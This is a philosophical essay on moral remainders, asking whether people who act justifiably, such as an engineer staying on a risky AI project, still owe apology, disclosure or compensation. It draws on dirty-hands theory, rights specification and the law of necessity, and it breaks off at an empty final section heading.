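# What People Owe for Taking Part in Risky Technology Projects They Believe Are Justified

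## What a moral remainder is

A driver finds a cyclist bleeding badly on a country road. The only quick way to the hospital runs across a farmer's field, so she drives through his fence and over a strip of his wheat, and the cyclist lives. Almost everyone would say she did the right thing. Most people would also say she still owes the farmer something. She should at least tell him what happened to his fence, and perhaps pay for it.

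Philosophers use "moral remainder" or "moral residue" to mean whatever a person still owes, and whatever is still wrong, after she has acted in a way that was justified overall. The harder cases include politicians and soldiers who do serious harm for sound reasons, and people who build dangerous technology, who may put whole populations at risk while believing, perhaps correctly, that the world is safer with them in the job. If remainders are real and create duties, such people can be right about their choice and still owe something for it.

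### Williams and Nozick

The modern discussion starts with "Ethical Consistency", a 1965 essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, reprinted in his 1973 collection *Problems of the Self*. Williams tried to describe a conflict between two moral judgments by comparing it with conflicts of belief and of desire.

Someone believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. At least one of his two beliefs must be false, and once he decides which, he no longer holds it. But when a person wants two things and can have only one, choosing one doesn't stop him from wanting the other. He may look for a substitute or, if the chance has gone for good, feel regret.

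Williams thought that a conflict between two moral "oughts" resembles a conflict of desires. When a person ought to do two things and cannot do both, choosing one does not show her that the other claim was mistaken. She may regret neglecting it and try to "make it up" to the people whose claim it was, even while fully convinced that she acted for the best. His extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's tragedy, whose fleet could not leave Aulis until he sacrificed his daughter. Even if Agamemnon accepted every argument about his responsibilities to the expedition and had no doubt that he had chosen correctly, he would still lie awake at night because he was certain of what he had done.

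Moral conflicts can seem to involve a contradiction. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen 2011) describes a moral conflict as a case in which a person ought to do a, ought to do b, and cannot do both. By the agglomeration principle, if she ought to do a and ought to do b, then she ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that she ought to do both. Williams's answer was to reject agglomeration, because a person in a conflict thinks that she ought to do each thing but does not think that she ought to do both. Beirlaen replies that this also rules out inferences we should keep. Suppose a man ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He plainly ought to perform the alternative service, but this can't be inferred without agglomeration. Beirlaen would therefore let two oughts combine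 if, and only if, the person can satisfy both.

This does not solve the whole problem, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives another derivation of the contradiction that does not use agglomeration. If a person ought to do a and ought to do b, doing b rules out doing a, and she ought to do whatever her obligations necessarily involve, then she both ought and ought not to do a. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the principle about what obligations involve. A simpler solution for anyone who only wants to make sense of remainders is to treat the overridden ought as a consideration with its own weight, rather than as a final verdict on what to do. A person can have weighty considerations on both sides without contradiction.

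Williams wrote that a person may understandably try to make things up to those she neglected, but not that she must. The American philosopher Robert Nozick moved from this impulse to a duty in "Moral Complications and Moral Structures" (1968). In a footnote in *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) reports Nozick's suggestion that a "duty to make reparations" may remain after someone breaks a rule for good reasons. Walzer notes that Nozick did not call this guilt, but thinks the two notions are closely connected.

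The "may" in that suggestion matters because many outweighed reasons leave no duty behind. Someone who can afford one sizeable gift and chooses one of several worthy charities owes the others nothing. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, makes a related objection to Williams, arguing that a further step is needed to explain why a person should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. A remaining duty needs, if anything, more explanation than regret does. The farmer must therefore have something that the charities that were passed over lack, and the usual answer is that he had a right.

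### Overridden duties and surviving rights

A pro tanto duty (Latin for "to that extent") is a duty with real weight that stronger reasons can override. The standard simple example comes from Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend, and the friend, now out of his mind, asks for it back. The duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return the weapon, but the borrower still owes it to his friend, and presumably he should return it once his friend is no longer dangerous. Some philosophers, following W. D. Ross, call such duties "prima facie" duties, a phrase that can wrongly suggest they only seemed real at first.

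Plato's case is also not a moral dilemma in the strict sense. Philosophers usually reserve that word for a conflict in which neither requirement overrides the other, so that the person does wrong whichever she chooses. A remainder can exist even when the right choice is clear, as it was for the driver who left the farmer with a broken fence.

In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without justification. The driver infringed the farmer's right to his property, whereas a joyrider who drove through the same fence would have violated it.

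Unlike the joyrider, the driver has a lesser-evil justification, meaning that harming someone was permissible because it prevented a much greater harm. This differs from consent. If the farmer had given her permission, he would have waived his right, and she would have infringed nothing. It also differs from the defence of someone who hurts an attacker, since on most views an attacker forfeits part of his protection. In a lesser-evil case, the victim has neither waived nor forfeited his right.

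Eggert argues for moral remainders using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the bystander may turn it, that is only because doing so saves five lives. This justification has nothing to do with the one man or anything he did or agreed to, so it does not cancel his right not to be killed. Eggert concludes that the bystander may owe an apology and some effort to address the wrong, and that victims in such cases may have a claim to compensation. Her argument gives a good reason to think that the man's right survives, but one can accept that and still doubt that any particular duty follows. Specificationists would deny that the man had such a right here, because they hold that rights contain exceptions and that a justified act does not go against any right.

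The gravest cases are those of people with dirty hands, who do wrong in order to do what is right overall. Michael Walzer, the American political theorist whose footnote preserved Nozick's suggestion, took the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre and argued that such people should accept punishment. One of Eggert's examples is a real case from September 2002, when Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered his subordinates to threaten a man with torture. The man had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy four days earlier and, after hours of interrogation, would not say where the boy was. Daschner feared for the child's life. If Daschner had to give the order but it still wronged the prisoner, he had dirty hands.

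It is unsettled how grave a wrong must be to count as a case of dirty hands. Walzer himself changed his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. His 1973 article allowed for dirty hands in an election campaign, but he later held that they arise only when a community's survival is at stake. The driver hardly qualifies on either view, but she still has a moral remainder. That makes "moral remainder" the more useful term for people who do risky work but have committed no atrocity.

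### What to do, as opposed to what to feel

Much of the writing on remainders is about emotion. Agent-regret is the regret a person feels at having caused a harm, even without fault. Guilt is the sense of having done wrong, and critics of the idea of dirty hands, such as Kai Nielsen, point out that a person can feel guilty without having done wrong.

What a person should do is a separate question from what she should feel, and it matters more to the people affected. If the driver visits the farmer the next day, explains, and pays for the repair, he has little left to complain about, even if she feels little regret. His fence stays broken if she feels dreadful for a month but never contacts him. Eggert also separates the two questions. She thinks that regret can be fitting after a justified wrong, but she does not rest her case on it, since emotions can be mistaken. In her view, an overridden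 duty may leave behind what she calls rectificatory duties, or duties to put something right, and these would hold whatever the agent felt.

Such duties would themselves be pro tanto. The driver need not leave the cyclist in the emergency room to find the farmer. An explanation could also put somebody in danger, in which case it should be delayed or never given.

A person might have to acknowledge what she did, apologize for it, compensate those she harmed, or accept blame or even punishment. She might have to make amends, which means acting to set right a harm or a damaged relationship. One way to do this could be counter-work, which is work meant to reduce the kind of harm or risk she contributed to. She might have to disclose what she did to people who do not know of it. If she is still taking part, she might have to set exit conditions by deciding and stating in advance which events will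 lead her to stop or leave.

None of this applies to someone whose participation was unjustified. She has the ordinary duties of a wrongdoer, starting with the duty to stop. She may also owe apologies and compensation, but giving them does not entitle her to continue, just as sending the villagers a cheque every year does not entitle a factory to keep poisoning their river. Someone with a moral remainder acted rightly, so she may continue, but she still has to work out what she owes while she does.

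Sincere belief is not enough to put someone in this position. Walzer, drawing on J. L. Austin, distinguishes justifying an act, which typically means denying fault, from excusing it, which typically means admitting fault. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks her project is worth its dangers may have a good excuse, but she has no justification and has to stop when she discovers the mistake.

### An engineer who stays

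Suppose an engineer at an AI company helps train a powerful model, and she believes the project has a 2 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. She stays in the job, reasonably believing that her presence makes the project slightly safer. If she left, the company would go ahead without her, and the chance would rise to 2.1 in 100 because her replacement would miss some of the faults she catches.

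If the engineer is right to work on the project, her position has something in common with the driver's. The people whom the project endangers have not waived or forfeited anything, and her justification comes from the extra danger she averts, not from their consent. But her work may never cause damage as easy to identify as the driver's broken fence. If the catastrophe never comes, it is hard to point to anyone she has harmed, and if it does come, there may be nobody left to compensate. She is also one of many contributors, she did not decide that the project should exist, and she draws a salary from it. The driver crossed the field once, whereas she goes back to work every day, and each time the facts that justified her staying could have changed.

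It is also not obvious that the engineer's hands are dirty. According to the encyclopedia's entry on dirty hands, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein has suggested the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies in refugee camps whose food and medicine warring factions exploit. The agencies must either abandon people in distress or stay and contribute unintentionally to harms that others inflict. Like the agencies, the engineer intends no harm and depends on other people's decisions. But the comparison is slightly too favorable to her, because food and medicine are harmless until someone diverts them, while what she helps to make is, by her own estimate, dangerous in itself.

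## Whether a justified act leaves any duty behind

If the driver owes the farmer nothing, it is hard to see why the engineer would owe anything to the people her project endangers. The argument that the driver does owe him something has three premises.

1. The driver had a real duty to the farmer not to break his fence.
2. Nothing cancelled this duty. The cyclist's injuries gave her a stronger reason to break the fence, but they did not release her from her duty to the farmer.
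3. Someone who fails to meet a duty that nothing has cancelled owes some response to the person to whom she had it.

So the driver owes the farmer some response. Eggert does not put her view this way, but her claim that people may owe an apology or compensation relies on similar reasoning. She thinks an overridden duty keeps its force because nothing has removed it.

"Some response" is vague, and could mean a phone call or a prison sentence. The premises also don't include the claim that the driver did wrong. Eggert does believe that a justified act can still be wrong, and many sceptics attack that stronger claim, but they could refute it without showing that the farmer should go without an explanation or a new fence.

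### Counting the farmer's loss

Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best consequences. Walzer began his essay on dirty hands with a dispute between three philosophers. Thomas Nagel had suggested, with some worry, that a person might have to choose between two wrong acts when he must either break an important moral principle or let a disaster happen. Brandt (1972), in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, held that this could not happen, because by following the right guidelines and calculations, the person could always find that one of the acts was right or that it did not matter which he chose. R. M. Hare explained that someone could wrongly believe he faced such a choice when the principles he learned growing up conflicted with the conclusions of more careful moral reasoning, which settles what he should do. Nielsen (2007) sides with Brandt and Hare in *There is No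 Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, and Eggert cites him among the critics who think one act cannot be both right and wrong.

Their view suggests a strong reply to the argument above, though none of them wrote about this case. The farmer was entitled to have his loss taken into account, and the driver took it into account when she judged that a life mattered more than a fence and a strip of wheat. If she now owes him something for the same loss, it seems to be counted twice. For a consequentialist, the rule against breaking other people's fences has authority only because of the good it usually does, so it had none when following it would have killed someone.

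In her reply, Eggert argues against what she calls political consequentialism, the view that people in politics must put outcomes first. She grants that the bystander may turn the trolley, but insists that killing the one man is still a moral sacrifice. She thinks someone whose only moral aim is to produce good outcomes cannot make sense of that sacrifice.

But a consequentialist can accept that there was a sacrifice. The man's death is a terrible loss, and her calculation included it. She denies that he was also wronged, which is what Eggert needs to establish. A reviewer of Eggert's paper raised nearly the same objection, that a consequentialist could agree that circumstances restrict our choices and still deny that the choices leave a remainder. Eggert answers in a footnote that such an account would be missing something. That describes the disagreement fairly but gives a consequentialist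 no reason to change her mind.

A better reply considers the driver's choice before she acts. Suppose she could reach the hospital just as quickly through the farmer's fence or through an identical fence of her own. Most people would say that she should break her own. If only the amount of damage mattered, she would have no reason to prefer either fence. A consequentialist can answer that breaking her own causes less resentment and does less to weaken a useful rule. This seems to reverse the explanation, since the farmer would resent the damage because the fence was his. The example supports the premise that the driver had a real duty to him in ordinary circumstances, but it does not show that the duty applied, or survived, when a life was at stake.

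### Rights with exceptions

A specificationist can agree that the fence matters because it belongs to the farmer. She denies only that his right covered this kind of emergency.

Shafer-Landau's *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995) is the most careful defence of the view. It uses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard finds an empty cabin, breaks in, eats the owner's food and burns her furniture to keep warm. The owner seems to have an exclusive right to her cabin. If she does, other people have a duty to stay out unless she lets them in, and if they have that duty, it is impermissible for them to enter. But it is surely permissible for the hiker to enter, because he would otherwise freeze to death.

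Shafer-Landau resolves the conflict by rejecting the first claim, that the owner's right to the cabin has no exceptions. He thinks that her right is absolute, meaning that nothing can override it, but that it never extended to keeping out people in the hiker's position. Other specificationists reach similar conclusions. Eggert reports that Hillel Steiner calls properly defined rights "compossible", meaning that they never conflict, and that for John Oberdiek "what is justifiable is not opposed to any right in any way".

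Anyone who believes in pro tanto duties can also avoid the problem by saying that the hiker had a duty to stay out but was permitted to act against it. Shafer-Landau replies that this would not be a full duty, since to have a full duty not to do something just is to be forbidden to do it. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use the word "duty" and partly about what rights are for. On the second question, Eggert repeats Thomson's objection to writing exceptions into the right to life. If we must first decide when it is permissible to kill people, their right becomes a conclusion of moral reasoning when it should be a starting point, and it cannot explain why any killing is impermissible.

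Shafer-Landau had already answered Thomson, and his answer also works against Eggert. The exceptions to a right might be few and general, so that we can know most of what the right covers before any hard case comes up. And those who say that the hiker infringed a right must weigh the same considerations to decide when infringing a right is justified, so the need for weighing doesn't count against one theory more than the other.

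The man on the side track is a harder case for specificationism. It seems odd that he should have no right not to be killed by the trolley just because five people happen to be on the other track. Shafer-Landau answers that the man hasn't lost any right. He has the same right to life as everyone else, with the same exceptions, and by bad luck one of them applies to him. Similarly, two people may both have a right not to be killed unless they are about to kill someone, and only the one who draws a gun loses its protection. This comparison is only partly helpful, because the gunman, unlike the man on the track, did something to lose that protection.

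Eggert's view that the man's right still prohibits killing him fits this case better. But specificationists deny that his right prohibits it, so Eggert has described an attractive alternative without showing that they are mistaken.

Thomson and Feinberg thought they had independent evidence that the hiker infringes the owner's right. He owes the owner compensation, they said, and nobody owes compensation unless he has infringed a right. Shafer-Landau grants for the sake of argument that the hiker owes compensation, though he does not think this is obvious, and the philosopher Jesse Spafford has attacked the idea that people owe compensation for justified harm. The weaker part of the argument is the link between compensation and infringement. A motorist who fills his tank at a petrol station owes the owner money, although he has infringed none of the owner's rights by taking the petrol. And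 a person who runs across a stranger's lawn to save a child from drowning next door surely owes the stranger no compensation, although Thomson and Feinberg hold that she has infringed the stranger's right.

The lawn example also makes trouble for the argument's last premise, because the rescuer's duty is neither cancelled nor met, yet it seems to leave nothing behind. One could defend the premise by saying that she should explain herself if the stranger asks what she is doing on his grass. But that response may be so slight that the overridden duty explains very little. The driver owes more than the rescuer because of the broken fence, and a specificationist can also appeal to that damage.

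### What guilt can prove

Many people who defend the existence of moral dilemmas argue from feelings, with little or no mention of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with a student described by Sartre. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to join the Free French, but he was his mother's only consolation. They argue that he will appropriately feel remorse whether he fights or stays at home, and that remorse is appropriate only in someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whatever he chooses.

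Critics object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. Remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong, whereas even intense regret does not. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain, but she has no reason to think she wronged him. Everyone can agree that Sartre's student should feel bad, but anyone who insists that he should feel remorse, and not just deep regret, is already assuming that he has done wrong.

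The persistence of guilt can also be explained without assuming that a duty remains. Many psychologists think that moral emotions are automatic and that people fall back on reasoning when the automatic response isn't enough, for instance when two rules conflict. These emotions probably evolved because they discourage behaviour that usually damages social life. If so, a person who breaks an important rule for excellent reasons should expect to feel guilty anyway. People even feel guilty when they have broken no rule. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Bill, a careful driver, kills a seven-year-old boy whose sled skids under his car. Bill could not have seen him coming and was not at fault, but he feels something very like guilt. Few people in his place could calmly say that they owed the boy's parents no apology.

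This explanation weakens guilt as evidence of wrongdoing, but it does not show that Bill owes the parents nothing. On the most developed recent version of the view, someone like Bill does have obligations. In *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, Lane (2025) wants to hold both that a right act cannot also be wrong and that distress can be appropriate after a right act. One of his examples comes from the television series *The West Wing*, in which the American president orders the assassination of a foreign official who supports terrorism. Lane thinks the president's distress could be fitting even if the order was right, but he classifies it as agent-regret, which he takes to be a response to a requirement to take responsibility for the consequences of what one does, including those for which one is not to blame. He draws here on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who calls the virtue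 behind this requirement "the nameless virtue". What exactly the person must do is for her and those she harmed to negotiate.

On this account the driver did nothing wrong but still has obligations to the farmer, which come from the damage and not from the overridden duty. She would presumably have similar obligations if she had skidded through his fence on ice. The two explanations lead to different conclusions when someone breaks a duty without causing harm. Suppose someone breaks a promise for a good reason and the other person happens to lose nothing. She should still explain herself if overridden duties leave remainders, but if only harm creates the obligation, it is not clear that she has to do anything. The engineer is in a similar position as long as her project endangers people without hurting them. Lane's proposal also requires someone to negotiate with, and it is unclear who could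 negotiate for the man on the side track once he is dead.

The debunking argument does not refute Eggert, because her case does not rest on emotions. She also does not infer the original duty from a later duty to compensate, as Thomson does. Avoiding both arguments is sensible, but it leaves her with little to say to someone who doubts that the duty survived. She relies on the claim that nothing removed it. A specificationist will reply that the duty never applied, and a consequentialist will reply that outweighing it was enough to remove it.

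### Demanding the impossible

Most of the standard arguments against moral dilemmas are about logic. People who believe in dilemmas can usually answer these arguments by rejecting a principle such as agglomeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Marcus has also argued that rules are consistent as long as people could obey them all in some possible world. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, objects to dilemmas on moral grounds instead.

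Sayre-McCord starts from *Sophie's Choice*, the novel by William Styron in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will. Sayre-McCord argues that saying Sophie does wrong whichever child she saves treats a victim as a wrongdoer, because it holds her to a standard she cannot meet. He compares this to a god who arranges the world so that his creatures cannot keep all his commandments, and then condemns them for failing.

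To turn this reaction into an argument, he takes any moral theory on which there are dilemmas, provided that it also treats demanding the impossible as unfair. Sayre-McCord constructs a "fairer counterpart" to the theory, which is the same except that it replaces the two conflicting requirements of a dilemma, to do A and to do B, with a single one. Writing O for "she ought to", the change is from

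O(A) and O(B)

to

O(A or B).

Under the counterpart theory, Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and does no wrong if she saves one. She need not treat the choice as trivial, because the counterpart can keep everything in the original theory that made it wrong to toss a coin over a child's life. It has the same values as the original and nearly all of the same supporting arguments, but it lacks a feature that is unfair by the original's own standards, so it is better by those standards. If we should believe in dilemmas only when the best moral theory includes them, then we should not believe in them.

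Sayre-McCord's favourite objection to his own view is that it confuses a better theory of morality with a theory of a better morality. Two friends might work out what the law is and then design a fairer legal system, but their success would be no evidence that the fairer laws were already in force. He replies that morality is different, because working out which principles deserve our allegiance is part of working out what the principles of morality are. This reply is appealing if one thinks that moral principles must be justifiable to the people who have to live by them, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that moral facts hold even when they are cruel. Sayre-McCord says he is torn over whether it makes sense to call morality unfair.

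Even if the argument succeeds, it does not release the driver from all duties. Sayre-McCord uses "wrong" to mean that blame or guilt is appropriate. He allows that a person can rightly act against an obligation and still owe an explanation, an apology or an effort to compensate, for instance because she has disappointed someone's legitimate expectations. He also mentions Adam Smith's discussion of Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Smith called such offences "piacular", meaning that they call for atonement, though he thought nobody involved was in the least guilty.

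### What a sceptic can still accept

Hardly any of these sceptics would say that the driver owes nothing for the fence. Shafer-Landau thinks the hiker very likely owes the cabin's owner compensation. He points out that the considerations in the owner's favour still count even if they fall short of a right, and that a specificationist can appeal to them too. So a person can reject the argument from overridden duties and still accept many of the same duties for other reasons, though those reasons do not all support the same duties.

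Some of these duties need very little theory. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee, although she did nothing wrong. The philosopher Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach will probably talk to Belinda, encourage her and suggest how she could improve, which is no more than basic decency. It would likewise be decent for the driver to go to the farmer, explain what happened and say that she is sorry about his fence. She may also offer him money out of decency, but that hardly gives him a firm claim to any, or gives anyone a reason to punish her.

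Fairness gives a stronger reason to compensate the farmer. He bore the cost of a rescue that benefited someone else, only because his field was in the way, and it seems unfair to leave the whole loss with him. But it is not obvious that the driver should be the one to pay, since the cyclist gained far more than she did, and a public fund for such cases might be fairer still. She should at least tell the farmer what happened, because otherwise he cannot ask anyone for help with the cost. An apology would not spread the loss, and if Sayre-McCord is right, fairness counts against blaming people who had no better option.

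Consequentialists can appeal to incentives. Shafer-Landau sketches, but does not endorse, the principle that people must pay when they take what belongs to others without permission, because the results would be very bad if they didn't have to. The same reasoning supports disclosure, because nobody can check a claim of emergency that the driver keeps to herself. It may also support work that makes similar emergencies rarer. It could even support penalizing people who acted rightly, if that kept others from inventing emergencies, though the driver would not deserve the penalty. All of these duties depend on their effects. If a large bill for fences would lead drivers to leave cyclists by the roadside, the bill should be smaller, or perhaps there should be none.

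The strongest argument for a duty to repair the damage may be one that a specificationist can offer. Adam Slavny has developed the idea that permission to harm can be conditional on compensation. A motorist may take petrol on condition that he pays for it. Similarly, the farmer's right might be that nobody breaks his fence except to save a life, and then only if she pays for the damage. On this view, the driver violates his right only if she never pays. She also has to tell him that she broke the fence, so that he can collect. If she pays, she need not apologize, because she has violated no right.

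The condition cannot be too strict. A driver with no money may still save the cyclist, so her permission could depend on no more than a reasonable effort to repair the damage. But it could also depend on conditions other than payment. The hiker may use the cabin because of the blizzard, but he may not stay for the summer. Someone whose permission depends on an emergency has to notice when the emergency ends, so a sceptic also has a reason to accept exit conditions. The idea is least helpful in the gravest cases. The bystander cannot repair anything for the man on the side track, so if turning the trolley is permissible, the permission cannot depend on making it up to him.

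## Compensation for harm that was justified

A real legal case resembles Feinberg's example of the hiker who broke into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1910), a shipowner tied its ship to someone else's dock to protect it from a storm. This probably saved the ship, but it damaged the dock. The court agreed that the action was justified but held that the shipowner still owed the dock's owner compensation.

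Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, the Supreme Court of Vermont had considered a case in which another boat tied up at a private dock in a storm and the dock's owner untied it. The court held that necessity justified what would otherwise have been a trespass, and that the owner was liable for the harm to the boat and its passengers.

Schauer (2022), in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, warns against combining these decisions into a single rule that people in an emergency may use other people's property if they pay for the damage. The Vermont court never directly considered whether the boat's owner would have had to pay for damage to the dock. The Minnesota judges read the Vermont decision as requiring payment, although its remark that "every one ought to bear his loss to safeguard the life of a man" suggests the opposite. If that remark is right, the farmer may have to pay for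 his own fence, because the driver broke it to save a life, whereas the shipowner in Minnesota was saving a ship.

Legal scholars also disagree about why the shipowner had to pay. Among those whom Schauer cites, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky trace the duty to the invasion of a property right. Gregory Keating thinks the shipowner's act was a wrong, though a justifiable one, while George Fletcher objects to calling it a wrong. George Christie surveyed the law and concluded that it rarely requires compensation in cases of necessity. In *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, Steel (2026) compares private necessity with public necessity, defence and other grounds, and argues that some of the law's puzzling distinctions are defensible and others should change. *Vincent* is good evidence that, at least in law, someone can have a duty to pay for harm from a justified act, but it is much weaker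 evidence that the duty comes from a right that survived the emergency.

### The compensation thesis

The rule in *Vincent* has a moral counterpart, which Spafford (2025) calls the compensation thesis in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*. The thesis holds that if A infringes a right of C's and thereby imposes a cost on C, A has a duty to compensate C for at least part of that cost, and nobody else acquires a similar duty. The last clause is the demanding one, since someone who thinks a public fund should pay for the farmer's fence agrees that he should be compensated but rejects the thesis.

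Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson both accepted the thesis, although Spafford reports that Thomson made exceptions, including one for people who infringe a right blamelessly. Both treated the hiker's debt as evidence that the owner's right had survived, so they needed an independent reason to believe in the debt. Most readers believe in it simply because it seems obvious.

Loren Lomasky argued that who should pay depends on whose projects an act advances, a project being roughly a long-term aim around which a person organizes her life. Sheltering in the cabin lets the hiker go on with his projects and does nothing for the owner's, so leaving her with the bill would be wrong. This argument fits the cases of the hiker and the shipowner well, but Spafford points out that the person who infringes a right is often not the one who benefits. The driver gained nothing by crossing the field, so if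 Lomasky is right, the cyclist should probably pay for the fence.

The legal philosopher John Gardner had an argument that does not depend on who benefits. He thought that when someone fails to do her duty, the reason behind the duty remains. A passenger who forgets to pay her bus fare can no longer pay before she travels, but the company still needs the money to keep running buses, so she has the same reason to post it a cheque afterwards. Spafford replies that every other passenger also has this reason, because a cheque from anyone would help the company just as much. Gardner could answer that the passenger who forgot has a special reason to pay, but that would assume what he was trying to prove.

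This reply seems right about the bus but less convincing about promises. If a man promises to drive his sister to the airport and then oversleeps, his reason to pay for her taxi comes from his promise, and his neighbours promised her nothing. The driver's duty to the farmer is more like the bus fare, which is a problem for Gardner. Everyone had a duty not to break the farmer's fence, and for the same reason.

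### A blameless mistake

Spafford thinks we should abandon the compensation thesis, and his main argument starts with a mistake. An unforeseeable glitch causes a woman's computer to send an email from her account, asking someone to do something and giving him permission to do it. He does it, and it costs her a great deal. Spafford adapts the case from Tom Dougherty and leaves the act unspecified, but suppose that the recipient is her neighbour and that he cuts down an old tree in her garden. Three claims now seem plausible:

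1. The neighbour wronged her by cutting down the tree.
2. The compensation thesis is true.
3. It would be unfair to make the neighbour bear the whole cost, and no acceptable theory of rights can require this.

They cannot all be true, because if he wronged her and the thesis is true, he must pay.

It is hard to deny that the neighbour wronged her, since she never consented and did nothing that could have forfeited her right. Spafford thinks that cutting down the tree was impermissible, although the neighbour was not to blame for it. A specificationist might say that her right has an exception for people who receive convincing emails, but that would make cutting down the tree permissible.

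The philosopher Renée Jorgensen rejects the third claim. She grants that it is somewhat troubling to make a careful person pay, but somebody has to bear the loss, and she thinks it would be even more unfair to leave it with the victim. One can add in her support that the loss resulted from the neighbour's choice, not from anything the victim did. Jorgensen also notes that some people are more exposed to such mistakes than others. If a social practice regularly gives a false impression of what a woman has agreed to, she might have to bear the losses from many people's mistakes without compensation, whereas requiring compensation would make each of them pay only for his own.

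Spafford answers that Jorgensen has overlooked the possibility that the neighbour and the victim each bear half the loss. If two people made the same sort of mistake about her, all three could split each loss equally, and she would bear no special burden.

Spafford defends this with luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for one person to be worse off than another unless some choice of hers justifies it. It seems fair that a woman who wrestles a coyote for fun should bear the cost of her own injury. But if a woman goes running in a safe part of a city and is bitten by a coyote that has just escaped from the zoo, it seems unfair that she should bear the cost, because she could not have foreseen it. The neighbour could not have foreseen the cost of his mistake either, so it seems unfair that he should bear all of it. Spafford still thinks the neighbour has to apologize, and that the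 apology marks the difference between infringing someone's right and merely being involved in an accident.

This conclusion is close to the compensation thesis, which requires only partial compensation, because a neighbour who pays for half of the tree has partially compensated its owner. The two views differ more when other people could share the loss. If the tree was worth $6,000 and a thousand equally well-off people shared the cost, each would bear $6, and the neighbour would owe no more than anybody else. But if nobody collects the money from the others, the owner receives $6 from the neighbour and is still $5,994 worse off. Bazargan-Forward (2026), in *Compensation and Necessity in War*, suggests that a luck egalitarian might then at least split the loss between the neighbour and the owner, which would leave the neighbour with a substantial debt.

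The argument from blameless mistakes does not apply to the hiker, who acts permissibly and knows that he is breaking a window somebody will have to replace. Few people would think it unfair to ask him to pay for it, so there is little reason to accept the third claim in his case. Spafford acknowledges in a footnote that some people may want to limit the compensation thesis to costs the agent could foresee, and says his paper can supply a principled reason for doing so. The limited thesis still covers the hiker, the shipowner and the driver. It also covers anyone who knowingly endangers other people for good reasons, at least if the harm she foresaw happens.

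Luck egalitarianism might reduce what such people owe, though. The blizzard was bad luck for the hiker, and perhaps everyone should share the costs of bad luck, including the price of a window. But this is a reason to set up a fund, and until one exists, it would be odd for the hiker to tell the owner that he owes her almost nothing because everyone else should contribute too.

### Permission on condition of repair

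Slavny's idea that permission to harm can depend on compensating the victim explains why the hiker owes something and avoids most of this dispute. Fornaroli's review *Making Up for What?* lists it as "conditional permissibility", one of four grounds on which Slavny thinks people can owe compensation. The other three are wrongdoing, responsibility for a harmful outcome, and fairness.

Bedke (2010), in *Explaining Compensatory Duties*, has a similar view. He denies that duties of compensation come from intruding on a right or breaching a duty not to harm, and derives them from a single duty either not to harm or to compensate. With O again standing for "ought to", his proposal replaces

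O(not harm), and then, after a harm, O(compensate)

with

O(not harm or compensate).

If the hiker had a separate duty not to harm the owner, he broke that duty and then made up for it. If he had only the single duty, he fully met it by paying.

Stated so simply, the single duty is too permissive, because it would let a vandal break windows for fun as long as he sent cheques. Even a very generous cheque would not make this acceptable. Bazargan-Forward, borrowing from Robert Goodin, explains that the vandal made a choice that belonged to the owner, even if she would have been equally happy with an intact window or with a broken one and his money. The hiker therefore needs an emergency as well as a willingness to pay.

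It also matters how well the hiker can repair the harm. Slavny distinguishes between negating a harm and counterbalancing it. Negating a harm means making the victim's future life go exactly as it would have gone without the harm, as the hiker might do by replacing the window before the owner came back. Counterbalancing it means leaving her equally well off overall, but in a different way. If the owner had been inside and the flying glass had cut her hand, the hiker could at most have given her something to outweigh the pain. Slavny thinks harms are easier to justify when someone can negate them, though other considerations may still forbid them.

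One difficulty with conditional permission is that the payment comes later. If the hiker breaks in during January and decides in March whether to pay, it is unclear before March whether he acted permissibly. Bazargan-Forward accepts that there may be no answer until then and finds nothing strange in this. Eating a meal in a restaurant, for example, is permissible only if one then pays for it. Eating is not wrong in itself, and neither is leaving without paying if one has eaten nothing, but it is wrong to eat and then leave without paying.

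One objection is that we can make any innocent act look wrong by combining it with a later offence. If a man goes to the gym, eats dinner and drives home drunk, going to the gym was still not wrong. Similarly, one might say, the hiker acted well in January and badly in March. Bazargan-Forward replies that this division is arbitrary. We could just as well take the hiker's refusal to pay as given and say that he should not have broken in, since not paying would not have been wrong if he had never broken the window.

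The division does not seem entirely arbitrary, because by March the hiker can no longer choose not to break in. If he meant to pay in January and later became stingy, it is natural to criticize only his later decision. But if he never meant to pay, there was already something wrong with the break-in. So we can accept that his permission to break in depended on his paying, and still judge the break-in by whether he intended to pay.

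### Whether the rescuer or the rescued should pay

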